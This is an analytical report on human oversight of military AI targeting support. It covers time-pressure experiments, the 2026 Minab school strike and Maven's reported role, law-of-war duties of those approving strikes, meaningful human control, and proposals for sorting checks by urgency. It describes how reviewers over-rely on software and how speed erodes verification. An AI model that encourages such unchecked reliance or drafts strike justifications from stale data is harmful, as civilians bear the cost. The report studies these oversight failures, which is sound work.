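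The AI and the shorter time limit each slightly reduced participants' sense of responsibility, though it remained high. On a scale from −100 to 100, participants rated their responsibility at 75 without the AI and 69 with it, and at 73 with 15 seconds and 71 with 4 seconds.

*Split-Second Decisions*, a preprint, reports on a similar task in which an AI gave cadets and officers some obviously wrong suggestions. Participants made more wrong and morally questionable choices when the AI recommended them, but time pressure did not increase the effect. This is only partly reassuring, because reading a short scenario in 15 seconds is already hurried. Experiments of this kind may therefore compare hurried decisions with even more hurried ones and miss what happens when a review shrinks from 14 minutes to three. The scenarios also stated the risks to civilians, whereas a real reviewer may have to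 discover them.

In a harder setting, Hurault, Jarry and colleagues (2026) at the French air force's research centre had 40 military aircrew fly a low-altitude mission in virtual reality for *Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters*. Every 90 seconds, a simulated drone proposed a target by showing an image and a statement about where the target was relative to a landmark. The aircrew had up to ten seconds to say whether the statement was correct, and half the statements were wrong.

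The participants could see everything they needed to check the proposal, yet at first they were wrong about half the time, which is no better than chance. They usually answered before time ran out, after seven or eight seconds on average. They made mistakes because it was hard to rotate the image mentally while flying close to the ground.

Eighteen of them then spent 45 minutes at a desktop computer practising exactly the judgement that the test required. They judged 160 similar proposals and got feedback after each one. The next day they still got 25 per cent of proposals wrong, down from 48 per cent, and their average response time had fallen from 7.5 to 6 seconds. The error rate of the 22 who had no training fell much less, from 51 to 43 per cent. Workload ratings fell by about the same small amount in both groups, so the trained aircrew did not find the mission noticeably easier than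 the others did.

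## What went wrong in the Minab school strike?

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the Iran war, the American military destroyed a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. The building had once been part of a military compound, and American targeting data still listed it as such. This is the clearest case so far in which neither an AI decision support system nor the people using it caught a wrong target, and it happened under wartime conditions that no experiment has reproduced.

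### The strike and its investigators

Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School and its grounds during morning lessons. American forces also attacked a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps that day, less than 100 yards from the school. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026) summarises the report of a United Nations fact-finding mission, which counted seven detonation points across the two sites. According to the mission, the first missile struck the school's lower floor, and the second soon struck the upper floor, where children had moved.

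Reported death tolls differ. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) gives the two lowest. *U.N.-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran* (NHPR, 2026) includes Iranian state media's figure. The highest comes from a United Nations transcript of a statement by Farida Shaheed, the special rapporteur on the right to education.

| Who gave the figure | Killed |
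|---|---|
| Prosecutor in Minab | 156, including 120 children |
| Independent investigators | 157, including 123 children |
| Iranian state media | 168, most of them children |
| UN special rapporteur | At least 175 |

The two lower figures come with a breakdown of the victims, so they are probably more reliable.

The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and President Trump at one point suggested that Iran was to blame. But no other country in the war has Tomahawks. Shalev reports that Admiral Brad Cooper conceded in May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. An Israeli military spokesperson told Human Rights Watch (2026) that Israel was not aware of any Israeli strikes in the area.

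The Pentagon began its investigation in March. In June, KABC's *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reported that it was in its final stages, but in September the Pentagon said that the work "remains ongoing", according to The Times of Israel's *UN mission*. In mid-November, *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, by the legal scholars Amann and Dannenbaum (2026), examined whether the strike had broken the law of war, but had to rely on evidence available to outsiders. The Pentagon had still not published a report by early December.

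Most of what outsiders know about the targeting process comes from officials who took part in the Pentagon's investigation and spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. The Los Angeles Times published Bloomberg's account in September as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. The officials described many small, preventable failures rather than one catastrophic decision. They know the evidence firsthand, but they chose what to reveal and said they could not share everything.

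### The building changed but its record did not

The school's history can be established without relying on anonymous officials. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, cited by Military Times, found that the wall between the school and the base was built between 2013 and 2016. Bloomberg reports that the walls and separate entrances were completed in 2017. A picture from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch, rows for assembly and play markings on the ground. The school also had its own website and was active on social media.

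The evidence for the military's side of the story is mostly second-hand. Sources briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. Bloomberg reported that an intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded remarks about them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, which targeting staff rely on.

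So human judgement had worked at least partly. The analyst saw that the site had changed, though it isn't clear whether he or she recognised a school. A better analyst would not have helped much, because the remarks would have ended up in the same unconnected system, but connecting the two systems might have helped.

Extra hours in February 2026 would have helped only if somebody had used them to look at the building again or to search the second system. The entry had stayed wrong for about nine years after the walls went up, even though nobody was preparing to bomb the site for most of that time.

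A display that showed when an analyst last confirmed what the building was for might have prompted a reviewer to open a recent picture. A percentage score probably would not have. The building had once been part of a base, so a score based on that old classification could have been high.

### A thousand targets for the first day

In the last days of February, the officials said, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air attack. Planners were to find strikes that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. The Revolutionary Guard's navy was a high priority because of its role in the Persian Gulf and the Strait of Hormuz. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with its old classification, and it was among the recommended targets for the first day.

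The officials said the demand left less time to finalise targets and created a sense of urgency. In past conflicts, staff had spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets, and Maven condensed much of that work into several minutes. This figure covers drawing up the lists and comparing the targets with the operation's objectives. Imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders have traditionally reviewed targets afterwards, so the figure is not evidence that anyone spent only minutes verifying the school. But someone who works on a list for hours may notice an odd entry without looking for one, and the faster process gave people less chance to do that.

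A little more time might have been enough for this target if somebody had used it to look at a recent picture. If such a check takes five minutes, ten people could check 1,000 targets in just over eight hours. The United States chose when to attack, so a delay of one working shift would probably have made little difference to it. Proper vetting takes much longer than five minutes, and the planners did not know which entry was wrong. Still, the order to hurry does not by itself explain why staff left out such a quick check.

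The UN mission gave a different reason for the strike. It concluded that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, without adequately verifying it, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. If that is right, planners were not relying only on an old label, and some of the time pressure may have been real, because a commander can leave at any time. Both accounts could be true if the site was already on a list and a tip about the commander raised its priority. But if the tip was the main reason for the strike, updating the building's record might not have saved the school, because someone might still have believed that the commander was using it.

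### What staff expected Maven to notice

The officials said some people at Central Command relied too much on Maven's AI, expecting it to flag stale information or contradictions in the intelligence behind a target. It is not clear why they expected this.

In this case, people missed a problem because the software did not flag it, a form of automation bias that the West Point experiment could not test. The error also differed from ordinary overconfidence, such as believing that an image model recognises tanks better than it does. The staff seem to have counted on a check that Maven did not perform at all, so they could infer nothing about the target from the lack of a warning. Knowing Maven's error rate at identifying objects would not have corrected this misunderstanding, but a plain statement on the screen that nobody had checked the age of the intelligence might have.

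A spokesperson for Palantir, which makes Maven, said that the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence ..." and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with the company's Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data. They added that staff who use such tools often come to understand them differently from how the contract describes them.

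Palantir has an obvious interest in this reading of events, but its point about the data is consistent with everything else that has come out. That point doesn't show whether the product encouraged the misunderstanding. Maven merges many sources into one picture, and a user could easily assume that such heavily processed information has also been checked. Palantir employees maintain the software at Central Command's headquarters in Tampa, but outsiders don't know whether anyone there asked them what Maven checked.

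A written explanation could have made the error harder to notice. Military Times reports that the Claude model inside Maven ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes. It is not publicly known whether Claude did either for the Minab site. If it did, and had only the site's old classification, it would probably have written a clear and reasonable argument for attacking a naval base.

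After the strike, Palantir added new checks to Maven. According to a person familiar with the work, the software now rechecks the intelligence behind a target for anything that should rule the target out and for errors that human reviewers may have missed. The person said it had already caught some anomalies. This suggests that software could have done at least part of the checking that staff had expected of it. However, nobody has published how many bad entries the new checks miss, and the analyst's 2019 remarks could have triggered a warning only if Maven had access to them.

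The new checks also give staff a better reason to rely on Maven, and perhaps to look less carefully themselves. Software can give wrong answers with high confidence scores. In 2021 an American general described an experimental Air Force targeting program that was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions, while its confidence scores were 90 per cent.

### The reviewers nobody consulted

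In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians because of a mistaken identification. The Biden administration afterwards built up teams to prevent civilian harm. Their work included mapping civilian life around a target, estimating how many civilians were present and proposing less dangerous ways to strike. Defense Secretary Hegseth then dismantled most of these teams. People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that he cut them by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people across the department. Central Command's team went from ten people to one.

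No member of the team reviewed the Minab site. Such a review was not mandatory, but it had become routine. The officials blamed both the cuts and a decision to leave the team out of planning and operations.

Review by a civilian-harm specialist was probably the missing safeguard most likely to catch the error. An officer checking whether a building belongs to a naval base looks for evidence about the base, while a specialist would look for homes, clinics and schools near it. The military was going to attack the base anyway, so a map of its surroundings could have revealed the school even if nobody had doubted the target entry. The school had a website, so a specialist would not have needed secret intelligence to identify it.

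Even so, it is unclear whether the team's usual checks would have been enough. Its size would also have mattered. Ten people working eight hours a day for a week could have spent about 34 minutes on each of 1,000 targets, while one person would have had just over three. A sensible team would have concentrated on targets near civilians, such as a naval base in a town. But restoring the staff might have made no difference at Minab if planners still hadn't consulted them.

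### Did people or AI cause the error?

Military Times cites former military officials who told the news site Semafor that "humans — not AI — are to blame". They pointed to the outdated data that people had fed into Maven. Ihor Matviyuk, the director of a Ukrainian drone company, also thought the missiles had simply gone to the coordinates they were given, though he had no inside knowledge of the strike.

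The former officials have a good case. People maintained the record, and none of the accounts describes an image model mistaking the school for a barracks. Armed forces can make this kind of mistake without modern AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, partly because the databases meant to protect such buildings still listed the embassy at its previous address.

But even if people are to blame, AI may still be part of the explanation. Relying on software for a check it does not perform is a human error, but people can make it only if they have the software. Maven also helped a small staff turn a large number of old entries into strikes within a day. If the record had been correct, the school would almost certainly not have been on the list as a naval facility. Without Maven, planners using the same wrong record might still have made the mistake, or they might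 have prepared fewer targets and looked at each for longer. The data error therefore seems to be the best-supported cause. The haste, the reliance on Maven and the missing reviewers help explain why nobody caught it.

Sarah Yager of Human Rights Watch objects that these findings "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake". The UN mission's report, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times, goes further. It found that the United States had not done "everything feasible to verify" that the school was a military target. It said this failure "went beyond mere negligence" and that American forces had struck while aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object. Its evidence included the murals on the outside walls, the school signs and the playgrounds, all publicly visible before the strike.

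The mission also concluded that the school building was the "intended point of impact". This is consistent with the explanation based on old data. If that data listed the building as part of a base, planners could have aimed at it while being mistaken about what was there.

The mission had stronger evidence that the military failed to check than it had about what anyone knew. UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026) records that the mission interviewed 73 witnesses for the whole report, had no access to Iran and described its findings as partial. Shalev reports that the mission wrote to Washington three times and got no reply. Truthout's *UN Inquiry Finds US Strike on Minab, Iran, That Killed 123 Children* says the mission inferred recklessness partly from statements in which Trump and Hegseth dismissed measures to protect civilians. Those statements may show the leaders' attitudes,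 but they don't show what the person who approved this target had seen. Rona argues in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (2026) that the mission could have said more to make a convincing case.

The UN report is also not fully independent of the press accounts. MyJoyOnline's *UN experts find ‘reasonable grounds’ to believe US strikes killed 177 civilians* reports that the mission relied partly on media reports about the preliminary American inquiry when it attributed the strike to the United States. When the mission and the newspapers agree about what happened inside the American military, they may be drawing on some of the same leaks.

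### What only the Pentagon's report could settle

Without the report, nobody outside the investigation can say who approved the target, how long that person looked at it or what was on the screen. The target folder may have contained a recent picture that nobody opened, in which case more time might have saved the school. If it contained only old pictures, the reviewer would also have needed a reason to ask for a new one. Outsiders also don't know whether the school was on the no-strike list, whether a lawyer saw more than a summary, or how much the reported tip about a commander mattered.

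Maven's role is just as uncertain. Military Times reports that on March 12 more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether the military had used Maven to identify the school as a target and, if so, whether a person had verified it. Even a full answer to the first question might be hard to interpret, because software can leave a building on a list, move it up the list or merely display it. Only displaying it would leave the officer's choice largely unchanged.

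Investigators would also learn more by examining targets that turned out to be correct. Looking only at the one disastrous strike makes every weakness in the targeting process seem like a cause. Many of the other 1,000 targets may also have had old classifications, and probably few of them got a civilian-harm review. If hundreds of entries were equally out of date, most of the attacks hit military sites only because those sites had not changed. If the Minab entry was a rare exception, the military needs to find out why the checks that kept the other entries current missed this one.

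## What do law and policy require of the person who approves a strike?

UN investigators concluded that the United States had not done "everything feasible to verify" the Minab target. The phrase comes from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Iran never ratified it, but the ICRC and most governments consider its main rules on attacks binding on everyone as customary law. The American military accepts that it must take feasible precautions and not launch attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm. The treaty, which does not mention software, places its duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", whether the recommendation came from a colleague or from Maven.

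### Four duties that take time

Before approving a strike on the warehouse, the officer must do everything feasible to verify that it is a military objective. Many states define "feasible" as practically possible in the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations. Another drone flight may be feasible on a quiet afternoon but not when the rockets are about to launch. If she doubts whether a place that normally serves civilians, such as a school or a home, is being used for military purposes, the treaty requires her to presume it is not.

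She must also take feasible precautions to reduce civilian harm. She might choose a smaller bomb, wait until the market next door has closed, warn the residents or attack a different target that offers a similar advantage. She has to look for such options even if the harm from the original plan would be acceptable.

If civilian harm is still expected after that, she must judge whether the strike is proportionate. The treaty forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated", but it gives no formula for "excessive". A strike likely to kill four civilians could be lawful if the warehouse holds rockets aimed at a city, and unlawful if it holds only uniforms.

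Her last duty is to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. Facts change faster for some targets than for others. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written for UN talks on autonomous weapons, contrasts tanks and warships with a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use. A tank remains a military objective wherever it is. The warehouse is more like the bus, so the officer can rely much less on an old identification.

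The officer must do all this work in the time allowed for each target. With 2.9 minutes, the officer has on average less than a minute each for verification, precautions and proportionality, and no time left to check whether anything has changed since the last picture.

### What may a reasonable commander rely on?

Courts judge a commander by what she could have known at the time, not by how the strike turned out. In its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a "reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, would have expected. This standard excuses many honest mistakes. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway because it accepted that he could honestly have believed,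 though wrongly, that Soviet troops were close behind him. The standard does not excuse a commander who fails to look at information that is easily available.

The law does not require a commander who approves a strike to explain how a source works. Commanders have long relied on informants whose names they did not know and on instruments they could not have built. But a commander does need good reason to think that the source is reliable in the present conditions, and must make a reasonable effort to check it against other evidence.

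Suppose two officers each receive the recommendation "rocket depot, 85%". The first knows that analysts later confirmed 170 of 200 similar sites in the same region, and she finds nothing in a recent picture that contradicts the label. The second knows only the score and does not open the folder, which contains a photograph of market stalls. Neither officer can explain the score, but only the first has a reasonable basis for believing it.

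An unexplained recommendation is much less useful for judging proportionality. If the screen reads "strike is proportionate", the officer learns nothing about the military advantage, the harm or why one justifies the other. She can rely on a well-tested program to estimate how many people are nearby. But she should be able to explain in her own words why that many deaths would not be excessive, because the law requires her to make that judgement.

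The standard may also leave no one criminally responsible when many people handle a target. After the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, a committee advising the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor recommended against holding the aircrew responsible, because others had given them the wrong target. It also recommended against holding senior leaders responsible, because officials from another agency had misinformed them. By the same reasoning, everyone who handles a software error might escape criminal blame, although the state could still be responsible. The committee added that commanders must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating intelligence. A commander who allows her staff 20 seconds per target could breach that duty even if every reviewer did as well as anyone could in that time.

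### Dorsey's warning about numbers and speed

In *Proportionality under Pressure*, the legal scholar Jessica Dorsey (2025) argues that AI decision support could reduce proportionality to a calculation. She writes that militaries had already moved in that direction with blast-radius estimates, risk matrices and the *non-combatant casualty cutoff value*, a number of expected civilian deaths that guides how a strike is handled or who may approve it. AI supplies more figures of this kind, faster and for more targets. Commanders may then treat a strike that passes the numerical test as lawful and pay less attention to what the numbers leave out.

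If the cutoff is five expected deaths, a strike on a nearly empty depot that would probably kill four people does not need a general's approval, but a strike on rockets about to be launched at a city that would probably kill six does. The stri​ke on the rockets may be much easier to justify. The cutoff is a sensible way to send some cases to senior officers, but it does not determine whether the other strikes are lawful.

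Reviewers assess proportionality attack by attack, so nobody may ever consider the total expected harm from many strikes. If 1,000 strikes in a day are each expected to kill 0.5 civilians, the expected total is 500 deaths. A slower campaign could reach the same total, but its commanders would have more time to learn how many people the first strikes had killed and to correct the estimates for later ones.

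Dorsey also rejects the common assumption that errors in advice matter little because a person will correct them. The experience at Minab supports her on this point. There is less evidence that AI itself makes people accept more civilian harm. Neither Salatino and colleagues' Brussels experiment nor *Black Box Warfare* found that it did.

Supporters of military AI reply that faster analysis can improve verification. Software could do checks that no human team could do for 1,000 targets in an hour: comparing each target with last week's satellite picture, checking its address against lists of schools and clinics, and alerting staff when people move in after the damage estimate. Dorsey accepts that these systems can sometimes help prevent violations of the law. She also cites *The Irresponsibility of Not Using AI in the Military*, a 2023 article by Meerveld and colleagues.

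Such software would also raise the legal standard, since a check that takes seconds is feasible almost everywhere. A military that owned it would have little excuse for attacking a school on the basis of a nine-year-old classification. But staff benefit only if their headquarters buys the checking tools and gives them time to investigate the alerts. According to Just Security, an online forum on law and national security, tools that could support legal compliance or protect civilians remain underfunded. Palantir added its new checks to Maven only after Minab. The reply is convincing about what AI could do for verification, but Dorsey better describes how militaries have used the speed so far.

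### Meaningful human control over advice

Campaigners developed the idea of meaningful human control for autonomous weapons. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) extends it to decision support. Amoroso and colleagues had earlier identified three roles for people who control weapons: catching the system's failures, being answerable for the result, and making sure that a moral agent decides about life and death. They argue that even when a system only gives advice and a person approves every strike, that person cannot catch the system's failures if she lacks the time or information to find an error.

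Law and policy require decision-makers to be able to assess whether the system's picture of the situation is accurate, form a considered judgement about its recommendation, evaluate the likely effects of acting on it, and filter out bad advice. A reviewer who sees only a summary cannot check whether that picture is accurate, however much time she has.

They give two reasons why time can be short. *Inherent* scarcity comes from the situation; for example, a nuclear missile usually lands less than 30 minutes after launch. *Induced* scarcity comes from superiors who expect people to keep up with the software.

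Amoroso and colleagues use nuclear early warning as an example of inherent scarcity. Supporters hope that AI will recognise an attack sooner and give leaders more time to think. Amoroso and colleagues doubt that leaders would gain time, because officers would have to spend longer checking the AI's warning. If software detected a launch five minutes sooner but officers needed seven more minutes to check the warning, leaders would have two minutes less.

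They would have to check because even a very accurate system makes occasional mistakes, and nobody can predict which alarms will be false. Suppose a system assessed its data once a minute and wrongly reported an attack once in a million assessments. It would raise a false alarm about every two years, whereas no early-warning system has ever detected a real nuclear attack. The system might also make errors that no person would make, and because it is opaque, each alarm would take longer to investigate.

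This argument shows only that AI might add delay. Officers had to check warnings before AI too, as Petrov did in 1983, so the argument depends on whether AI warnings take longer to check than older ones. Software that compared satellite and radar data might shorten the check.

Gaza is their example of induced scarcity. They rely on investigations by +972 Magazine and Local Call, in which one source compared the work to a factory and said that superiors judged staff by how many targets they generated. They also argue that blame is unequal. An operator who wrongly overrules the software may be blamed personally, while one who follows bad advice can blame the software, so a reviewer worried about their career has a reason to accept its recommendations.

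Amoroso and colleagues argue from the reported error rate of about 10 per cent that Israel accepted the virtual certainty of attacking people it had no right to attack, and so breached the rules on distinction and proportionality as well as precautions. The arithmetic supports the claim of virtual certainty. If each approval has an independent one-in-ten chance of being wrong, the chance that 100 in a row are all correct is about 1 in 38,000.

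Every method of identification makes some errors, including purely human ones, and the law does not require perfection. The charge about precautions is the strongest, because a commander who knows that one name in ten is wrong has strong reason to order more than a 20-second check. She would also find it hard to claim that the errors surprised her. Whether she broke the other two rules depends more on what each file showed and how much doubt remained. The Israeli military disputes the facts.

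### When the enemy sets the pace

Inherent and induced scarcity are easy to tell apart when the examples are a nuclear missile and a daily quota, but harder to tell apart when an enemy speeds up. Amoroso and colleagues acknowledge that commanders facing opponents who use AI may have to decide in seconds, and they warn of a world in which "deliberation time itself becomes weaponized".

An artillery officer may have only four minutes before the enemy locates her guns and fires back. She cannot change that limit, but her army can ease the time pressure by spreading the guns out, moving them after each shot, building decoys or assigning more people to check targets. The time pressure she faces is therefore partly a result of her army's earlier decisions.

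Even in nuclear early warning, the time allowed for a decision is partly a choice. Leaders cannot change a missile's flight time, but they have to decide within it only if they plan to retaliate before the warheads land. A country whose submarines would survive the attack can wait.

A more useful question for each target is what would be lost by waiting. An enemy's speed can justify a quick decision to strike a launcher that is about to fire, but not a building that will still be there tomorrow. Striking a fixed site may sometimes be urgent, as with a headquarters directing an attack already under way, but somebody should have to explain why.

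Whether a rush is self-imposed matters legally because the duty to verify depends on what is feasible in the circumstances. If a self-imposed rush counted as one of those circumstances, a headquarters could lower its own legal obligations by raising its quota, which would defeat the purpose of the rule. However, the usual definition of "feasible" includes military considerations, and a government could argue that a fast tempo is itself a military advantage. The treaty does not settle how much weight that argument deserves.

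### Do the newer rules cover advice?

The law of armed conflict applies to every attack, including one that an AI system recommends. Most of the newer binding rules and draft rules that governments have written about machines concern autonomous weapons. Governments address systems that advise people mainly through policies and voluntary principles.

The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions that point out or prioritise targets for an operator, so the directive covers some advisory functions. It probably does not cover Maven, which compiles targets for many weapons.

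A draft defence bill for 2027 could reach further. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the version a Senate committee approved on June 10 covers military AI as well as autonomous weapons, although it also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of them. The bill would ban using AI to apply lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). Much then depends on the word "appropriate", and Lushenko, the Army officer who surveyed American officers about AI, told Small Wars Journal (2026) that such terms are open to interpretation. Another expert, Tsotniashvili, told the journal that putting the directive into law is necessary, but that making oversight "meaningful rather than ceremonial" takes more detail.

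The Political Declaration that the United States launched in 2023 covers advisory systems more clearly, because it applies to military AI in general. It calls for training people who use or approve such systems to understand the systems' limits and avoid automation bias. NATO's 2021 principles call for AI applications to be appropriately understandable and traceable. Britain adopted similar principles in 2022, including one on understanding a system's outputs, and issued a directive on dependable AI across its armed forces in 2024. None of these texts specifies how much time a reviewer needs or what she must be able to see.

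The most detailed international text covers only weapons. It is the *Rolling text* (2025) of the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), which meets under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In December 2025, the text described a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. A program that recommends a target and waits for an officer's approval does not fit that description, even if the officer always agrees.

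*GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that the drafters also moved the requirement of human judgement and control from the part of the draft about existing law to the part specific to autonomous weapons. The move matters for decision support because a statement that existing law requires human judgement would apply to every attack, whereas a special measure for autonomous weapons does not.

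According to the ICRC, the July 2026 draft from the UN's group of governmental experts would have required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. On September 3 the chair told delegates that he had softened the wording to systems that *can* be understood, because understanding is difficult to ensure (UN, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). The group adopted its report by consensus the next day, a UN transcript shows. Türkiye then stated that references to human judgement and control set no new legal standard, according to another transcript.

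States took up the report at a conference that ended in Geneva on November 21. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that they gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The United States and Russia opposed binding rules, and Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that delegates chose the word "develop" because some objected to "negotiate". A month earlier, 163 states had backed a resolution in the General Assembly's First Committee that called for negotiations.

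UN work on military AI beyond weapons is newer and less formal. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in the military domain and asked for views on the subject. Governments and other groups exchanged views in June 2026, and Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) raised automation bias, opacity and the danger that statistical outputs will replace legal judgement. These exchanges cover decision support, but they are not treaty negotiations.

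| Rules | Legal force | Do they cover advice? |
|---|---|---|
| Law of armed conflict | Binding | Yes, for every attack |
| Directive 3000.09 | Binding within the US military | Partly, where the advice is a weapon function |
| Political Declaration (2023) | Voluntary | Yes |
| NATO principles (2021) | Political commitment | Yes |
| British directive (2024) | Binding within British defence | Yes |
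| UN expert group's text (2026) | Not binding | No |

### The dispute in Congress

On September 16, 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives that holds hearings but cannot pass bills, examined military AI. Its hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists decision support alongside autonomous targeting and describes a debate among experts over whether existing law is sufficient. The five witnesses included Steven Feldstein, who criticizes the use of speed as a measure of victory, and representatives of Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told the commission that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions.

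The American and Russian governments hold that existing law is enough for autonomous weapons, according to a Reuters article carried by ThePrint. For AI that advises a person, that position is fairly strong on legal duties. "Everything feasible" is already a demanding standard, and the UN mission applied it to Minab without a new treaty. The position is weaker on enforcement because, as at Minab, outsiders seldom get the information they need to judge whether a reviewer met that standard.

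Some members of Congress are seeking more oversight of military AI. In July, *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) reviewed senators' efforts to regulate the technology and found that important gaps remained in the protection of civilians. In September, Democratic lawmakers wrote to defence officials that the Pentagon had put adopting AI ahead of governing it, which may have led to faulty operations (Briseño, 2026, *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations*). In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) proposed questions for legislators to ask the Pentagon about AI in targeting and its protections for civilians.

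The military ethicist Jovana Davidovic told Small Wars Journal that developers bear responsibility for what their systems do, and that their decisions matter more as systems become more autonomous. Developers' decisions also matter in systems that only give advice, since an engineer may have set the cut-off score for the target list. But the treaty's precautions bind those who "plan or decide upon an attack", and an engineer who set the score months before the war probably did neither.

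## Which proposals could preserve judgement without giving up useful speed?

No rule on military AI sets a minimum time for reviewing a target, so armed forces must work out for themselves when a slower decision is better. They have many proposals to choose from, but hardly anyone has tested them in a military headquarters. Most of the evidence comes from laboratories, hospitals and airports.

In the War on the Rocks article *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, Summers (2026) argues that Western militaries cannot both keep their present form of human oversight and use AI targeting at full speed, so they should redesign oversight before the systems are fully in place. He divides 24 hours by 1,000 strikes to get about 86 seconds per decision. That figure assumes that one team handles the targets one after another, so a headquarters with several reviewers working in parallel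 could keep more of its present oversight than Summers suggests.

### Sorting decisions by urgency

A military can decide in advance which decisions must be fast and slow down the rest. Navies already do this with the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that defends ships. Michael Horowitz explains in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, an interview with Schneider, that an operator can let the gun's algorithm pick and hit incoming missiles when there are too many to handle manually. The US Navy allows this setting only under strict conditions and with a well-known procedure. In *AI for Military Decision-Making*, Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025) want commanders to set similar limits on when, where and in what circumstances staff may use decision support. For example, a commander might allow quick approvals for launchers in open desert but forbid quick approvals in towns.

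Sorting takes little time during a battle because commanders write the rules beforehand. It fails if staff under pressure call everything urgent.

A simple calculation can help with the sorting. A check is worth its delay if:

*p* × *c* × *H* > *D*

Here *p* is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, *c* is the share of errors the check catches, *H* is the harm caused by an error and *D* is the harm caused by the delay. The table applies the formula to an air-defence crew whose software reports an incoming missile and to the suspected rocket depot. All the numbers are invented.

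| | Incoming missile | Fixed building |
|---|---|---|
| The check | Look again at the radar track (30 seconds) | Find a recent picture and telephone the analyst (20 minutes) |
| *p* | 1% | 5% |
| *c* | 50% | 60% |
| *H* | 200 deaths in an airliner | 30 deaths in a market |
| *p* × *c* × *H* | 1 death avoided | 0.9 deaths avoided |
| *D* | About 10 deaths | 0.01 deaths |

For the missile, *D* assumes that waiting raises the chance of a hit by 20 percentage points and that a hit would kill 50 sailors. For the building, it assumes a 0.1 per cent chance that the enemy uses the 20-minute delay to fire a rocket that kills ten people. On these numbers, the crew should fire at once, but the building should be checked first because the expected benefit of the check is 90 times the expected harm from the delay.

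The answer for the missile depends heavily on *p*. On a sea route full of airliners, *p* might be 20 per cent. The check would then prevent 20 deaths on average and cause only about 8, because a real missile would be less likely, so the same crew should look again. The answer for the building is much less sensitive to *p*, and the check would still be worth making even if only one recommendation in 1,000 were wrong.

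In practice *p* is often unknown. A score of "85%" does not mean that *p* is 15 per cent, and decoys can raise *p* without anyone noticing. Staff would probably have put *p* very low for the Minab school, because its record looked settled.

The value of *c* may also be lower than commanders hope. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from an American law school entrance test with help from an AI that was right 60 per cent of the time. Written explanations worked better than the other kinds of support, but people who had them corrected only 47.5 per cent of the AI's errors.

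*D* is small for one building but grows with the number of buildings to check. Checking 1,000 buildings for 20 minutes each would take ten reviewers about 33 hours. A country that chooses when to attack can start checking a day and a half earlier, but a headquarters in the middle of a battle may have to choose which buildings to check.

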